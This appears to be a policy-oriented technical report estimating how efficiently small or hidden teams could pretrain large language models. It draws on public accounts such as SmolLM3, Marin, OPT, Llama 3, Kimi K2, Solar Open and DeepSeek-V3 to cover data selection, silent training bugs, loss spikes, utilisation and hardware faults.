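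A team comparing datasets with small models can choose the wrong tests. Small models guess at many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, so their scores don't show which dataset is better. The Olmo 3 team instead measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, which improves long before the model starts getting answers right. It also dropped tests whose scores varied randomly. *DataDecide* (2025), a comparison of 25 datasets at 14 model sizes, found some tasks hard to predict at any size. It also tested eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes, and none beat ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute.

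The learning rate, which sets how fast the weights change, can also reverse which dataset wins a small test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a DataComp-LM dataset with a version from which they had removed more duplicates. The original won at one common learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. Data teams usually hold such settings fixed to make comparisons fair, but the team training the full-size model will tune them to the dataset it receives. The remedy is to run the small tests at a much lower learning rate than normal. Across 23 datasets, this made the rankings from models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters agree closely (a rank correlation above 0.95). This trick is hard to guess, but it can be explained in one sentence. The experiments did not test models larger than 1 billion parameters.

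Some choices do change with scale. In the benchmark-matching experiments, the best policy for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP was to keep the top 3% of text. For 10²³ FLOP, the researchers predicted that it would be best to keep the top 30% of one collection and the top 10% of another. A small model trains on so little text that a strict filter still leaves enough, whereas a large one needs variety. A novice team that tuned its filter on small models and never adjusted it would leave the final run short of useful text, and would have to test at several sizes to notice the problem.

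### Compute saved by better data

The fairest measure of a dataset is how much it reduces the compute needed to train an equally good model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* has the most careful figures, from over 500 models trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. Its own method, BETR, keeps pages that resemble benchmark questions. Each figure below is the factor by which a method reduces compute compared with using the same collection without further selection.

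| How the team selected text | Lightly filtered web | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC's own quality labels | – | 1.7 |
| DataComp-LM's classifier | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| BETR, aimed at other benchmarks | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| BETR, aimed at the benchmarks used for scoring | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The 4.7 in the bottom row, for lightly filtered web text, overstates the gain from selection, because on 39 other benchmarks the same model did no better than one trained without selection. Good selection therefore saves a factor of about three. The saving varies a lot by subject. The DataComp-LM classifier saved a factor of ten on easy science questions but nothing on a test of everyday physical common sense.

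A more famous comparison shows a larger saving. The DataComp-LM team trained a 7-billion-parameter model that nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta had trained its small model on 15 trillion tokens, far past the point where extra compute brings much improvement, so some of the saving comes from Meta's choice to train for that long and not from better data.

The benefit of filtering may also shrink in longer training runs. DataComp-LM's filtered data beat unfiltered text by 5.0 points after 140 billion tokens, but by only 1.5 points after 1.4 trillion. Scores rise more slowly as models improve, so the compute saved by filtering may not have fallen as much. Still, inexperience with data probably matters least in the longest runs.

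### What a newcomer can download

A newcomer can avoid most of this work. FineWeb, Nemotron-CC, DataComp-LM's selected 3.8 trillion tokens and the Olmo 3 data are free to download, along with much of the software that made them. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run at the draft agreement's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, less than a third of the Olmo 3 mix. Other developers already use such data with few changes. For example, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose makers took Olmo 3's midtraining mix and changed only a few parts.

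Leading laboratories publish far less. Penedo and colleagues describe the choices behind such datasets as closely guarded trade secrets, and even developers who release a model's weights seldom release the data. Mixing ratios are probably the least valuable of these secrets, since a few hours of experiments with tiny models will produce decent ones. Methods for making synthetic text are harder to replace, but outsiders can get some of their benefit by using text that strong models have written. Olmo 3's midtraining data, for example, includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini and other strong models.

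A hidden group would have more trouble getting material written by paid experts, because it would have to find the experts and explain what the work was for. The same is true to some extent of task environments, which are programs in which a model practises a job and receives a score.

Comparing finished models gives a rough idea of the gap. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model scored 39.7 on a group of coding tests, against 48.3 for Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model of the same size whose makers kept their data private. The scores were closer in mathematics, at 61.9 for Olmo 3 and 64.7 for Qwen 2.5, and Olmo 3 was ahead on questions answered in free text. The models also differ in ways other than their data, such as how long they trained. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, so the best private data today is presumably further ahead.

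Outsiders cannot measure that lead directly, so any figure for recipe efficiency is an estimate. Published improvements give some idea of the lead's size. BETR, when aimed at other benchmarks, beats DataComp-LM's classifier by a factor of 1.2 on one collection and 1.6 on the other. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports average savings of 1.27 to 2.42 times over rival methods, though those methods seem to include choosing pages at random.

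If the leading laboratories are ahead by one small unpublished improvement, a factor of 1.2, a competent team using the best public data has a recipe efficiency of about 0.8 from data alone. If they are ahead by two larger improvements, each a factor of 2, the team's efficiency is 0.25. **A reasonable estimate is therefore 0.25 to 0.8**, and a team that trained on lightly filtered web text instead would get about a third of that. The range applies to general knowledge and reading, and is based on runs at least a hundred times smaller than the ban threshold. The true figure could be well below 0.25 for programming and for long tasks done by agents, where expert-written material and task environments matter more.

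## Choosing settings and finding silent errors

Once it has its data, a team chooses dozens of settings for the run, including the size and layout of the model, the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model reads between updates). It also writes or adapts the program that spreads the work over many chips. Mistakes in either job seldom stop the run. If part of the program is wrong, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) usually still falls and the test scores still rise, but more slowly than they should. Such a bug is called a silent error because it makes the model worse without any warning.

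To notice a silent error, a team has to know how good the model should be at each point in training, and the loss is an imperfect guide. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long public guide from a company that hosts open models, gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia. It reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because an encyclopedia is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. Losses also can't be compared between models that split text into tokens differently.

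### Testing small before training large

Experienced teams rarely design a model from scratch. Hugging Face's playbook advises newcomers to start from a published model and change it only where a test shows that the change helps. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, is based on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and the first Qwen models were based on that of Meta's Llama. A team that does this benefits from thousands of experiments without repeating them. The playbook also lists the learning rate, batch size and other settings of eight well-known models, which anyone can copy.

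Hugging Face ran more than 100 tests for its 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3. The standard test of an architecture change trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on eight H100s. Each test changed only one thing, because a team that changes two things at once can't tell how each one affected the score. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be dropped, but one that helps needs a longer test before anyone relies on it.

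Some settings, above all the learning rate, have to change with the size of the model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists the rates that Meta used for nine models of the same design. The peak rate falls from 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, to 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the one with 13 billion. A team can find the best rate at three or four small sizes and extend the trend, or use a published method such as μP, which rescales a model's settings so that the best rate for a small model also suits a large one. The largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, broke the trend with a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and Meta had to lower it several times during training.

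The loss itself also follows a trend. If a team trains a series of models with more and more compute, C, the final losses usually lie close to a curve of the form

**loss = E + A × C^(−α)**

where E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and the team works out E, A and α from the small runs. The curve then gives a forecast for the large run. The Marin project, an open effort at Stanford University, published such a forecast before training a model with 10²³ FLOP in the spring of 2026. It predicted a final loss of 2.252, and the finished run beat that, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. A newcomer with no earlier models to compare against can use a forecast as a reference. If the large run comes out well above the curve, something is wrong with it. But a bug that was already present in the small runs shifts the forecast too,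 so the large run will look normal.

Most of this is easy to learn from public sources. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides for people who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models, gives advice from real runs on what to do and what to avoid. A novice can learn from such advice which tests to run, but it is less help in working out what an odd result means.

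### Loss spikes

Some faults are obvious, such as a loss spike, in which the loss suddenly jumps, typically after an unusually large update to the weights. The loss often soon returns to its old path. In worse cases it settles at a higher level, or keeps rising until the model is useless, which engineers call divergence. Engineers usually respond by going back to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved earlier) and continuing with a lower learning rate or without the text that came just before the jump.

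Meta did this repeatedly with the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, which it trained on 992 Nvidia A100 chips over about two months to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues noticed two warning signs. The run used a 16-bit number format with a narrow range, in which very small values round to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a scale factor to keep them usable. When the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash towards zero, and the outputs of the model's last layer grew sharply. The team therefore chose checkpoints from before the crash, after which those outputs would shrink again. It also tried replacing the optimiser with a simpler one, but progress soon stalled and it changed back. (The run also needed at least 35 manual restarts. The paper puts those down to hardware failures, which are a separate problem.)

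The lesson is now public in unusual detail because Meta released its logbook. According to *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post, the logbook runs to 114 pages and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people. *Resources* (2024), a list of similar logbooks, recommends them as some of the best ways to learn about instability. Newcomers may not need this lesson, because most recent models use BF16, a different 16-bit format whose wider range makes the scale factor unnecessary. A small team would have seen the divergence as soon as Meta did, but it might have taken longer to find a good place to restart, since that depended on watching the right numbers.

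Marin's case is a better test of whether written advice is enough. In 2025 the project trained a model with 32 billion parameters, using almost the same recipe as for its earlier 8-billion-parameter model. Marin's retrospective on the run describes far more loss spikes than before. The team posted the loss curve publicly and got contradictory advice. Some people said the model was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable as long as the loss recovered. The team tried three remedies that limited or skipped updates much larger than normal, but none ended the spikes. After 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss jumped and did not return to its old level.

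The cause probably lay in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Each token has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers. The model multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get an attention logit, which determines how much the first token draws on the second. If queries and keys grow too large during training, the logits can become very large too and make the model unstable. A technique called QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling every query and key to a standard size before the model multiplies them. Marin added QK-Norm to the damaged model and continued training from step 80,000. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

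The team had known about QK-Norm, and other developers had already reported that it prevented spikes. Marin left it out because the 8-billion-parameter run and trials at 22 and 70 billion had been stable without it. In its account of the repair, the team wrote ironically, "We were different." The small tests had misled experienced people who knew the literature. A novice team that copied a recent model such as Qwen3 might have done better here, because it would have included QK-Norm without needing to know its purpose.

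The Marin team suspects that better tuning could have made QK-Norm unnecessary. Marin's peak learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴ was well above the rates of 2 to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ in Hugging Face's list of settings. The episode used little compute. The failed repairs took about 20 billion tokens and the recovery another 10 billion, together less than 1% of the run.

A team can also find the problem beforehand. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that they trained their model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. They used Muon, an optimiser that gets more learning out of each token than AdamW, the standard one, but makes exploding logits more common. They discovered this in a trial with a smaller model, which had 53 billion parameters and used 9 billion for each token. Its largest logits quickly passed 1,000.

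QK-Norm did not fit their architecture, which never builds the full set of keys when the finished model is in use. The team invented a substitute, QK-Clip, which rescales the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each update, the program looks up the largest logit, S, in each attention head (one of many parallel units that do this matching). If S exceeds a limit τ, which the team set at 100, the program multiplies both sets of weights by √(τ/S). For example, if the largest logit is 400, the program halves both sets of weights, and the same text would then give a logit of 100. One part of the design needs a slightly different rule. *Kimi K2* reports that the largest logits stayed at the limit for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell into a normal range by themselves.

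The report gives the whole method in about ten lines of pseudocode. A small team could probably have found the problem too, since it showed up early in the trial. Running that trial model on 200 billion tokens would need about 10²² FLOP, which would take eight hours on 1,000 H100s or about three weeks on sixteen. Inventing the method is harder, but one team has now done that and published it. The method doesn't always work. In a test in *Musec* (2026), a small model trained with Kimi's method diverged at the highest of three learning rates, and *EnergyCal* (2026) proposes another way to reduce spikes in models of this type.

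### Errors behind a smooth loss curve

The best-documented silent error occurred in SmolLM3, which Hugging Face trained on 384 H100s for about a month. The company had already fixed a problem with the order of the training text when its engineers replaced the program that feeds text to the chips. The loss then looked noisier than before. The engineers recognised the pattern from a bug they had met years earlier, but people without that experience might have put the noise down to chance. They found that the new program was taking passages from each document in sequence, so one long, bad file could fill a whole batch.

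After the restart, the loss fell smoothly for two days. Then, at about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 scored worse on tests than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point, although it had nearly twice as many parameters and better data. The team had tested every change to the architecture and the data, so it suspected the training software. The main untested difference was tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer of a model between chips. SmolLM2 had fitted on one chip, but SmolLM3 needed two.

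To check, the engineers trained a model of SmolLM2's size with SmolLM3's recipe, once with the splitting and once without. The split version was clearly worse. The program had given both chips the same random seed, so the starting weights in the two halves of each layer were correlated when they should have been independent. The team found the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, fixed it with a couple of lines of code, and restarted the run from the beginning. Hugging Face reports that the restart and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, or 17% of the main run. If nobody had noticed the bug, the company would probably have ended up with a model about as good as SmolLM2 for almost twice the training compute.

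The earlier tests with 3-billion-parameter models had missed the bug because all the models contained it. Comparing two faulty models can still show which data or design is better, but it can't show that both are worse than they should be. To see that, the team needed a healthy run to compare against, and it had saved copies of SmolLM2 from each stage of training. A hidden team could get similar records from open projects, provided it copied one of their recipes closely enough for the comparison to be fair. It would also have to know to make the comparison. The seed bug is now public, and anyone who downloads the corrected software avoids it.

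The Marin model also had silent errors in midtraining, the final stage of its pretraining. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the finished model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The training data turned out to include the test's questions. This should have raised the score, but the leaked copies were in a different format, and the model had become worse at predicting the original one. Marin had already changed its software to remove the file with the questions, but an older copy was still on the cluster.

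A second problem was the shuffling of the training text. The program numbered the pieces of text from 0 to N − 1 and picked the piece for position x by the formula (a × x + b) mod N. This uses every piece exactly once as long as a and N have no common factor, but if a is small, the order is hardly random. With a = 3, the program reads every third piece in sequence, so neighbouring pieces from the same source end up together. The team suspected such a fault when the loss on the training text suddenly shifted but the loss on separate test text did not.

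Marin repeated the final stage from the start with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, later adding some code. The average score on 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2, and the GSM8K score from 54.7 to 69.1. The discarded attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s six days or 16 H100s a year. A careful novice could have noticed both faults, because the GSM8K score was obviously low compared with those of other open models and the shift in the loss was visible on the team's own charts. But a novice might well have released the model anyway, because most of its scores were good.

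OpenAI staff described a harder bug in a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in April 2025. It was in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a free machine-learning library. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, a summary of the discussion, says the bug was rare but kept appearing throughout the run, although the team had done several large trial runs first and monitored many statistics besides the loss. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the bug silently produced wrong results and took extensive debugging to find. It is unclear how much compute the team lost to it.

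Few small teams would have looked for a mistake in such a basic and widely used function. They would also have met it less often, since a random fault occurs a hundredth as often on 1,000 chips as on 100,000. OpenAI was also working at a new scale, and Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes the company's Amin Tootoonchian saying it could not have trained the model on precisely the same software as GPT-4. New software brings new bugs, but a hidden group that stays at a scale other developers reached years ago can use programs those developers have already debugged.

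### Small clusters: cheaper tests, costlier failures

A small cluster limits a team to smaller models, which cause fewer problems. According to Hugging Face, small models with cautious learning rates and good data rarely have loss spikes. A model that fits on one chip needs no tensor parallelism, so it can't have the bug that affected SmolLM3. Testing is also quick if the cluster isn't too small. A hundred of Hugging Face's standard tests would take a little over a day on 1,000 H100s, but two and a half months on sixteen.

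A failed run sets a small group back further than a large laboratory. A group with 1,000 H100s would need three months for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A laboratory with 100,000 would need about a day, so it could discard the result and start again several times in a week. The small group gets four attempts a year, and if it finds a serious bug only when a run ends, it has lost a quarter of its annual compute. It also learns more slowly. Hugging Face argues that teams improve mainly through practice, and that a team which trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one which trains a model every year.

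The group can reduce this problem by choosing shorter runs and checking them early. SmolLM3's engineers noticed their bug about 9% of the way through training. Three failures caught at that point would together waste less than a third of a run, while a single failure discovered at the end wastes a whole run. Recognising a bad run quickly is therefore the most important skill, and it is the one novices are weakest at, although good test suites and public records of other runs help.

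### The share that reaches the final model

Hugging Face published a full account of the compute used to pretrain SmolLM3, which is rare. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, or 63% of the total. Tests took 115,200, and the restart and debugging took 46,080. The 63% share slightly overstates the company's efficiency, because the total leaves out the work on SmolLM2, from which much of the recipe came.

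Developers who try more new ideas use a smaller share of their compute for the final training run. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* mentions that experiments can sometimes take ten times as much compute as the final run, which would put the final run's share at about 9%. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but probably more to develop, counting experiments. However, much of the experimental compute goes into inventing methods, and a hidden group could copy published ones.

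The share for such a group is 1 / (1 + tests + discarded runs), where tests and discarded runs are measured in multiples of the final run. The figures below are assumptions, except those in the SmolLM3 row.

| Team | Tests | Discarded runs and debugging | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, follows a proven recipe | 0.2 | 0.15 | 74% |
| Hugging Face (SmolLM3) | 0.42 | 0.17 | 63% |
| Experienced, changes a lot | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
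| Novice, copies closely, finds a bug halfway through | 0.2 | 0.5 | 59% |
| Novice, loses one full run | 0.4 | 1 | 42% |
| Novice, loses two full runs and tests heavily | 0.8 | 2 | 26% |

**An experienced team would thus put about 50% to 75% of its compute into the run it keeps, and an inexperienced one about 25% to 60%.** The ranges overlap because a disciplined inexperienced team that copies a good recipe can waste less than an experienced team that experiments. The experienced team's share is about 1.5 times the inexperienced team's at the middle of each range, and 3 times as large if the best experienced team is compared with the worst inexperienced one.

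These figures count only errors that a team finds. A novice team that never noticed a bug like SmolLM3's would not restart training, so its share would look excellent, but it would need almost twice the compute to train an equally good model. That loss belongs under recipe efficiency in the formula for usable compute, in addition to any loss from poorer data.

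## Keeping the machines running

A training run has to keep hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks. How well a team manages this determines utilisation and the share of time running, two of the terms in the formula for usable compute. This part of the work also eases more than any other as a cluster gets smaller.

### Splitting one run across many chips

Large models do not fit on one chip. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips also store gradients (the corrections to the parameters calculated from each batch of text) and the optimiser's records.

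*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta divided the training work among its chips. Tensor parallelism split each layer across eight chips in one server. Pipeline parallelism spread the layers across 16 such groups, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. Data parallelism trained 128 copies of the model on different text, for a total of 16,384 chips. For very long texts, Meta also used context parallelism, which splits a single text across chips.

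After each batch the copies combine their gradients, and no chip can start on the next batch until it has the result. The chips within a copy exchange data far more often than that. They sit idle when the data arrives late, so communication limits the speed of the whole run. Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers, and delays grow with distance. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that, in a newer Meta network, messages between racks take 7 times as long as messages within a rack, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long. Engineers therefore put the most frequent exchanges on the shortest links.

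This way of working also means that one fault can stop everything, because if a chip fails, the others wait for data that never comes. The usual remedy is to replace the faulty server, reload the last checkpoint on every chip and repeat the work done since.

### Utilisation

Utilisation figures count only the arithmetic the model requires. Meta got 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% with very long texts. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% for an earlier Llama model on 2,048 A100s, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives 55% for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, on 12,288 chips.

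These results come from experienced teams after tuning. The best public record of what tuning adds comes from Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Its makers trained it on 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips soon after the chip came out. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), each chip processed 4,000 tokens per second at first and 7,200 after optimisation. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, utilisation rose from about 13% to 23% of the B200's 16-bit peak. The run of 19.7 trillion tokens would have taken about 119 days at the first speed and about 66 at the second.

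Some of the gains came from finding mistakes that raised no alarm. One operation switched to a slower number format for accuracy and never switched back, and correcting this made training 13.7% faster. Spreading the run from 16 servers to 60 had cut the speed of each chip from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267. The team recovered most of the lost speed by dividing the servers into six groups of ten, so that most traffic stayed within a group.

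### Faults at two sizes

Meta's Llama 3 report also contains the best-known record of faults. In 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, the training run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops. About 78% of the 419 unexpected stops had confirmed or suspected hardware causes.

If all the chips ran throughout, they worked for 21.2 million chip-hours, with about one fault per 50,000 chip-hours. A cluster of that size had a fault roughly every three hours. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that, for jobs on more than 32 chips, the time between faults is inversely proportional to the number of chips. A cluster of 512 chips with Meta's fault rate would therefore stop about once every four days, and a cluster of 16 about once every four months.

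Other records suggest that small clusters are often less reliable than this. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses the Solar Open cluster, which Lablup's software managed. *LLM360 K2* (2025) covers an open model trained on 480 chips. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a figure from Meta for jobs on 1,024 chips. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects older cases, including BLOOM, an open model from 2022. These sources count faults differently, so only large differences between their figures are meaningful.

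| Run | Chips | Time between stops | Chip-hours per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, recent large job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta, typical research job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Meta, OPT | 992 | 8 hours | 8,000 |
| LLM360 K2 | 480 | about a week | 80,000 |
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 |
| BLOOM (chip failures only) | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 32,000 to 65,000 |

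Even at the worst of these rates, 512 chips would run for about 16 hours between stops.

A team limits the damage by saving checkpoints, but each save briefly interrupts training. Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a fault. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) gives the standard answer, which dates from 1974:

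**best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between faults)**

The figures below apply it to both sizes, assuming Meta's fault rate and 30 seconds for each save.

| | 16,384 chips | 512 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between faults | 3.1 hours | 4.1 days |
| Best interval between saves | 14 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 7% | 1.3% |
| Further loss if each restart takes 5 minutes | 3% | under 0.1% |
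| Further loss if each restart takes 3.3 hours | over half | 3% |

The last row shows why experience matters much less on a small cluster. Lablup found that restarting the Solar Open run by hand typically took 3.3 hours. A team that slow would lose more than half its time on 16,384 chips, but very little on 512. Meta needed significant manual work only three times in the 54 days because it had automated the rest. Building that automation takes skill that a small team doesn't need.

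Choosing the wrong interval also wastes little training time. For most of its run, Solar Open saved a checkpoint every 134 minutes, while the formula gives 45. Lablup puts the resulting loss at 2.2% of training time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. The formula isn't hard to find or derive. The team that trained Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, derived an equivalent rule from scratch in a short appendix to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

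At the other extreme, Meta expects a fault every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips. Restarting the whole run took up to 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% with a system that drops only the group of chips containing the fault and keeps the rest running. This system would be of little use to a group with 1,000 chips. Some of the know-how that outsiders lack solves problems that a hidden cluster wouldn't have.

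### Slow machines and slow storage

The formula assumes that the team notices a fault at once. A chip that only slows down produces no error message, but it slows the entire run because the other chips wait for it. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study of very large clusters in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips had this problem, and those jobs took about a third longer on average. On the Solar Open cluster, operators spotted slow servers only by comparing sessions. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a run, mostly because operators suspected it was slow. A novice team might accept the lower speed as normal.

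Storage caused worse trouble. When the Solar Open team first started training on all 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours, though tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. Each machine's traffic looked normal, but together the machines made so many small, scattered requests that they overwhelmed the storage system. The model's developer, the cloud operator, Lablup, Nvidia and the storage supplier diagnosed the problem together, and their changes cut the loading time to under eight minutes. A hidden group could not easily call in its suppliers for such help. Without the fix, and with a stop every 56 hours, reloading alone would have taken up about an eighth of the run's time. That is tolerable for one long run but very frustrating for a team that restarts often to test changes.

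### Restricted and unfamiliar chips

DeepSeek is the main example of a company that used low-level engineering to train a leading model on a modest cluster. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The model has many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the experts are on different servers, so tokens have to move between servers. Without low-level engineering, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

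To deal with this, the engineers wrote their own training framework and a schedule, DualPipe, that sends one batch's data while the chips process another. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also wrote their own communication routines, partly in PTX, a language close to the chip's own instructions, so that moving data took up only a small part of each chip.

The engineers did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which exposed a flaw in the hardware. When the H800 added up long lists of 8-bit products, it kept only about 14 bits of precision, and in one test the results were wrong by up to 2%. Some existing software used this limited precision by default. They had the chip move its running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 numbers. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

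DeepSeek-V3's main pretraining run took 2.66 million chip-hours over less than two months, and the team never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token. For 14.8 trillion tokens, this means the chips averaged about 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak, or under 20% of its 8-bit peak. Scher and colleagues assumed 50% of the 8-bit peak when they estimated that sixteen H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At the percentage DeepSeek achieved, the same chips would need about five years.

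This engineering made DeepSeek-V3 cheaper, but a less skilled group could still have trained a model on the same chips. If the chips had not overlapped communication with computation, the run might have taken up to twice as long. A group could also choose a conventional design that needs less communication but more arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of 394 billion FLOP per token for a conventional model with 72 billion parameters.

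Chips from a different maker are a more serious obstacle, because much of the public software and advice is written for Nvidia's. The evidence comes mostly from the press. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers in 2025. The results were not good enough, and the company allegedly turned to smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training. Novices would presumably do worse than DeepSeek's skilled engineers, though the report does not establish whether the hardware or the software was to blame.

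The position improved in 2026. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's announcement that a Huawei-led team had updated all of the DeepSeek model's weights using 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Many hidden groups would want to do the same kind of work, post-training an existing model on a small cluster. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, cautioned that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, although their chips ran finished models well.

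On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of its low-level software for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei needed DeepSeek's engineers to make its hardware useful, while DeepSeek needed chips it could buy. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper report that DeepSeek will train its next main model on Ascend chips. Li (2026) gives the date as 2027 in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. If DeepSeek succeeds, the barrier will have lasted about two years for one of the best teams. Others will be able to start from the software DeepSeek has published.

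### Training across separate sites

A group that divided its chips between several places would lose some of the advantages of being small, and a team that could run 500 chips in a single room might not manage it. Meta's 100,000-chip system, which spans several buildings, illustrates the difficulty. Each copy of the model stays in one building, and the buildings exchange data only to combine gradients. Even so, Meta designed a dedicated network and wrote new communication software that lets groups of chips leave and rejoin during training. Its buildings were also close together. Sites in different towns with ordinary connections would have longer delays and far less capacity, so the group's engineers would have to reduce the traffic without making the model worse. They would also need to work out whether a stalled run was due to a chip, a connection or their own program.

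### What open software supplies

For an ordinary run on Nvidia chips in one place, a team can download most of what it needs. PyTorch includes a method in which each chip stores a slice of the model and fetches the other slices when it needs them, so the team doesn't have to divide the layers by hand. The Solar Open team found that tensor and expert parallelism brought no benefit over this simpler method, even for its 102-billion-parameter model. PyTorch also has a recorder that shows which chips stopped communicating when a run freezes.

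Teams still have to choose between packages. Solar Open's makers found DeepSpeed stable but slow, and Megatron-LM promising but hard to work with. They settled on TorchTitan, which was over 50% faster than DeepSpeed for their model. Several of their fixes have since become unnecessary because PyTorch's developers solved the same problems for everyone. A team starting today would therefore get part of the increase from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second without needing to know about those problems.

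Basic restarts are also easy to automate. The team behind Salamandra, a family of open models, resubmitted its job by hand after each error, but the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that standard scheduling software can queue the next attempt in advance. On the Solar Open cluster, however, eight of twelve series of automatic retries failed, one of them after 30 consecutive attempts, because restarting could not fix the underlying fault.

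### Estimated ranges

The estimates below are for single-site clusters of about 500 to 1,000 Nvidia chips of a type that has been in use for a year or more.

| | Experienced team | Inexperienced team |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 35% to 50% | 20% to 35% |
| Share of time running | 90% to 97% | 70% to 92% |

The utilisation range for experienced teams covers most of the published figures. Solar Open's untuned speed was 56% of its tuned speed, and applying that ratio to the experienced range gives about 20% to 28% for novices. The novice range extends to 35% to allow for a team that trains a conventional model with mature software.

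*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) estimates that Meta's jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 chips run about 90% of the time, assuming well-timed checkpoints. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% over three months on 9,600 chips. An inexperienced team with Solar Open's fault rate and typical delay for manual restarts would be running about 92% of the time on 480 chips. With 1,000 chips and ten hours to recover from each fault, that would fall to about 70%. Very unreliable hardware could lower it further.

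**At the middle of these ranges, an experienced team gets about 1.8 times as much arithmetic from the same chips as a novice team, and in the extreme case about 3.5 times as much.** Most of the difference comes from utilisation, where a novice team can lose half its speed without seeing an error message.

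## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

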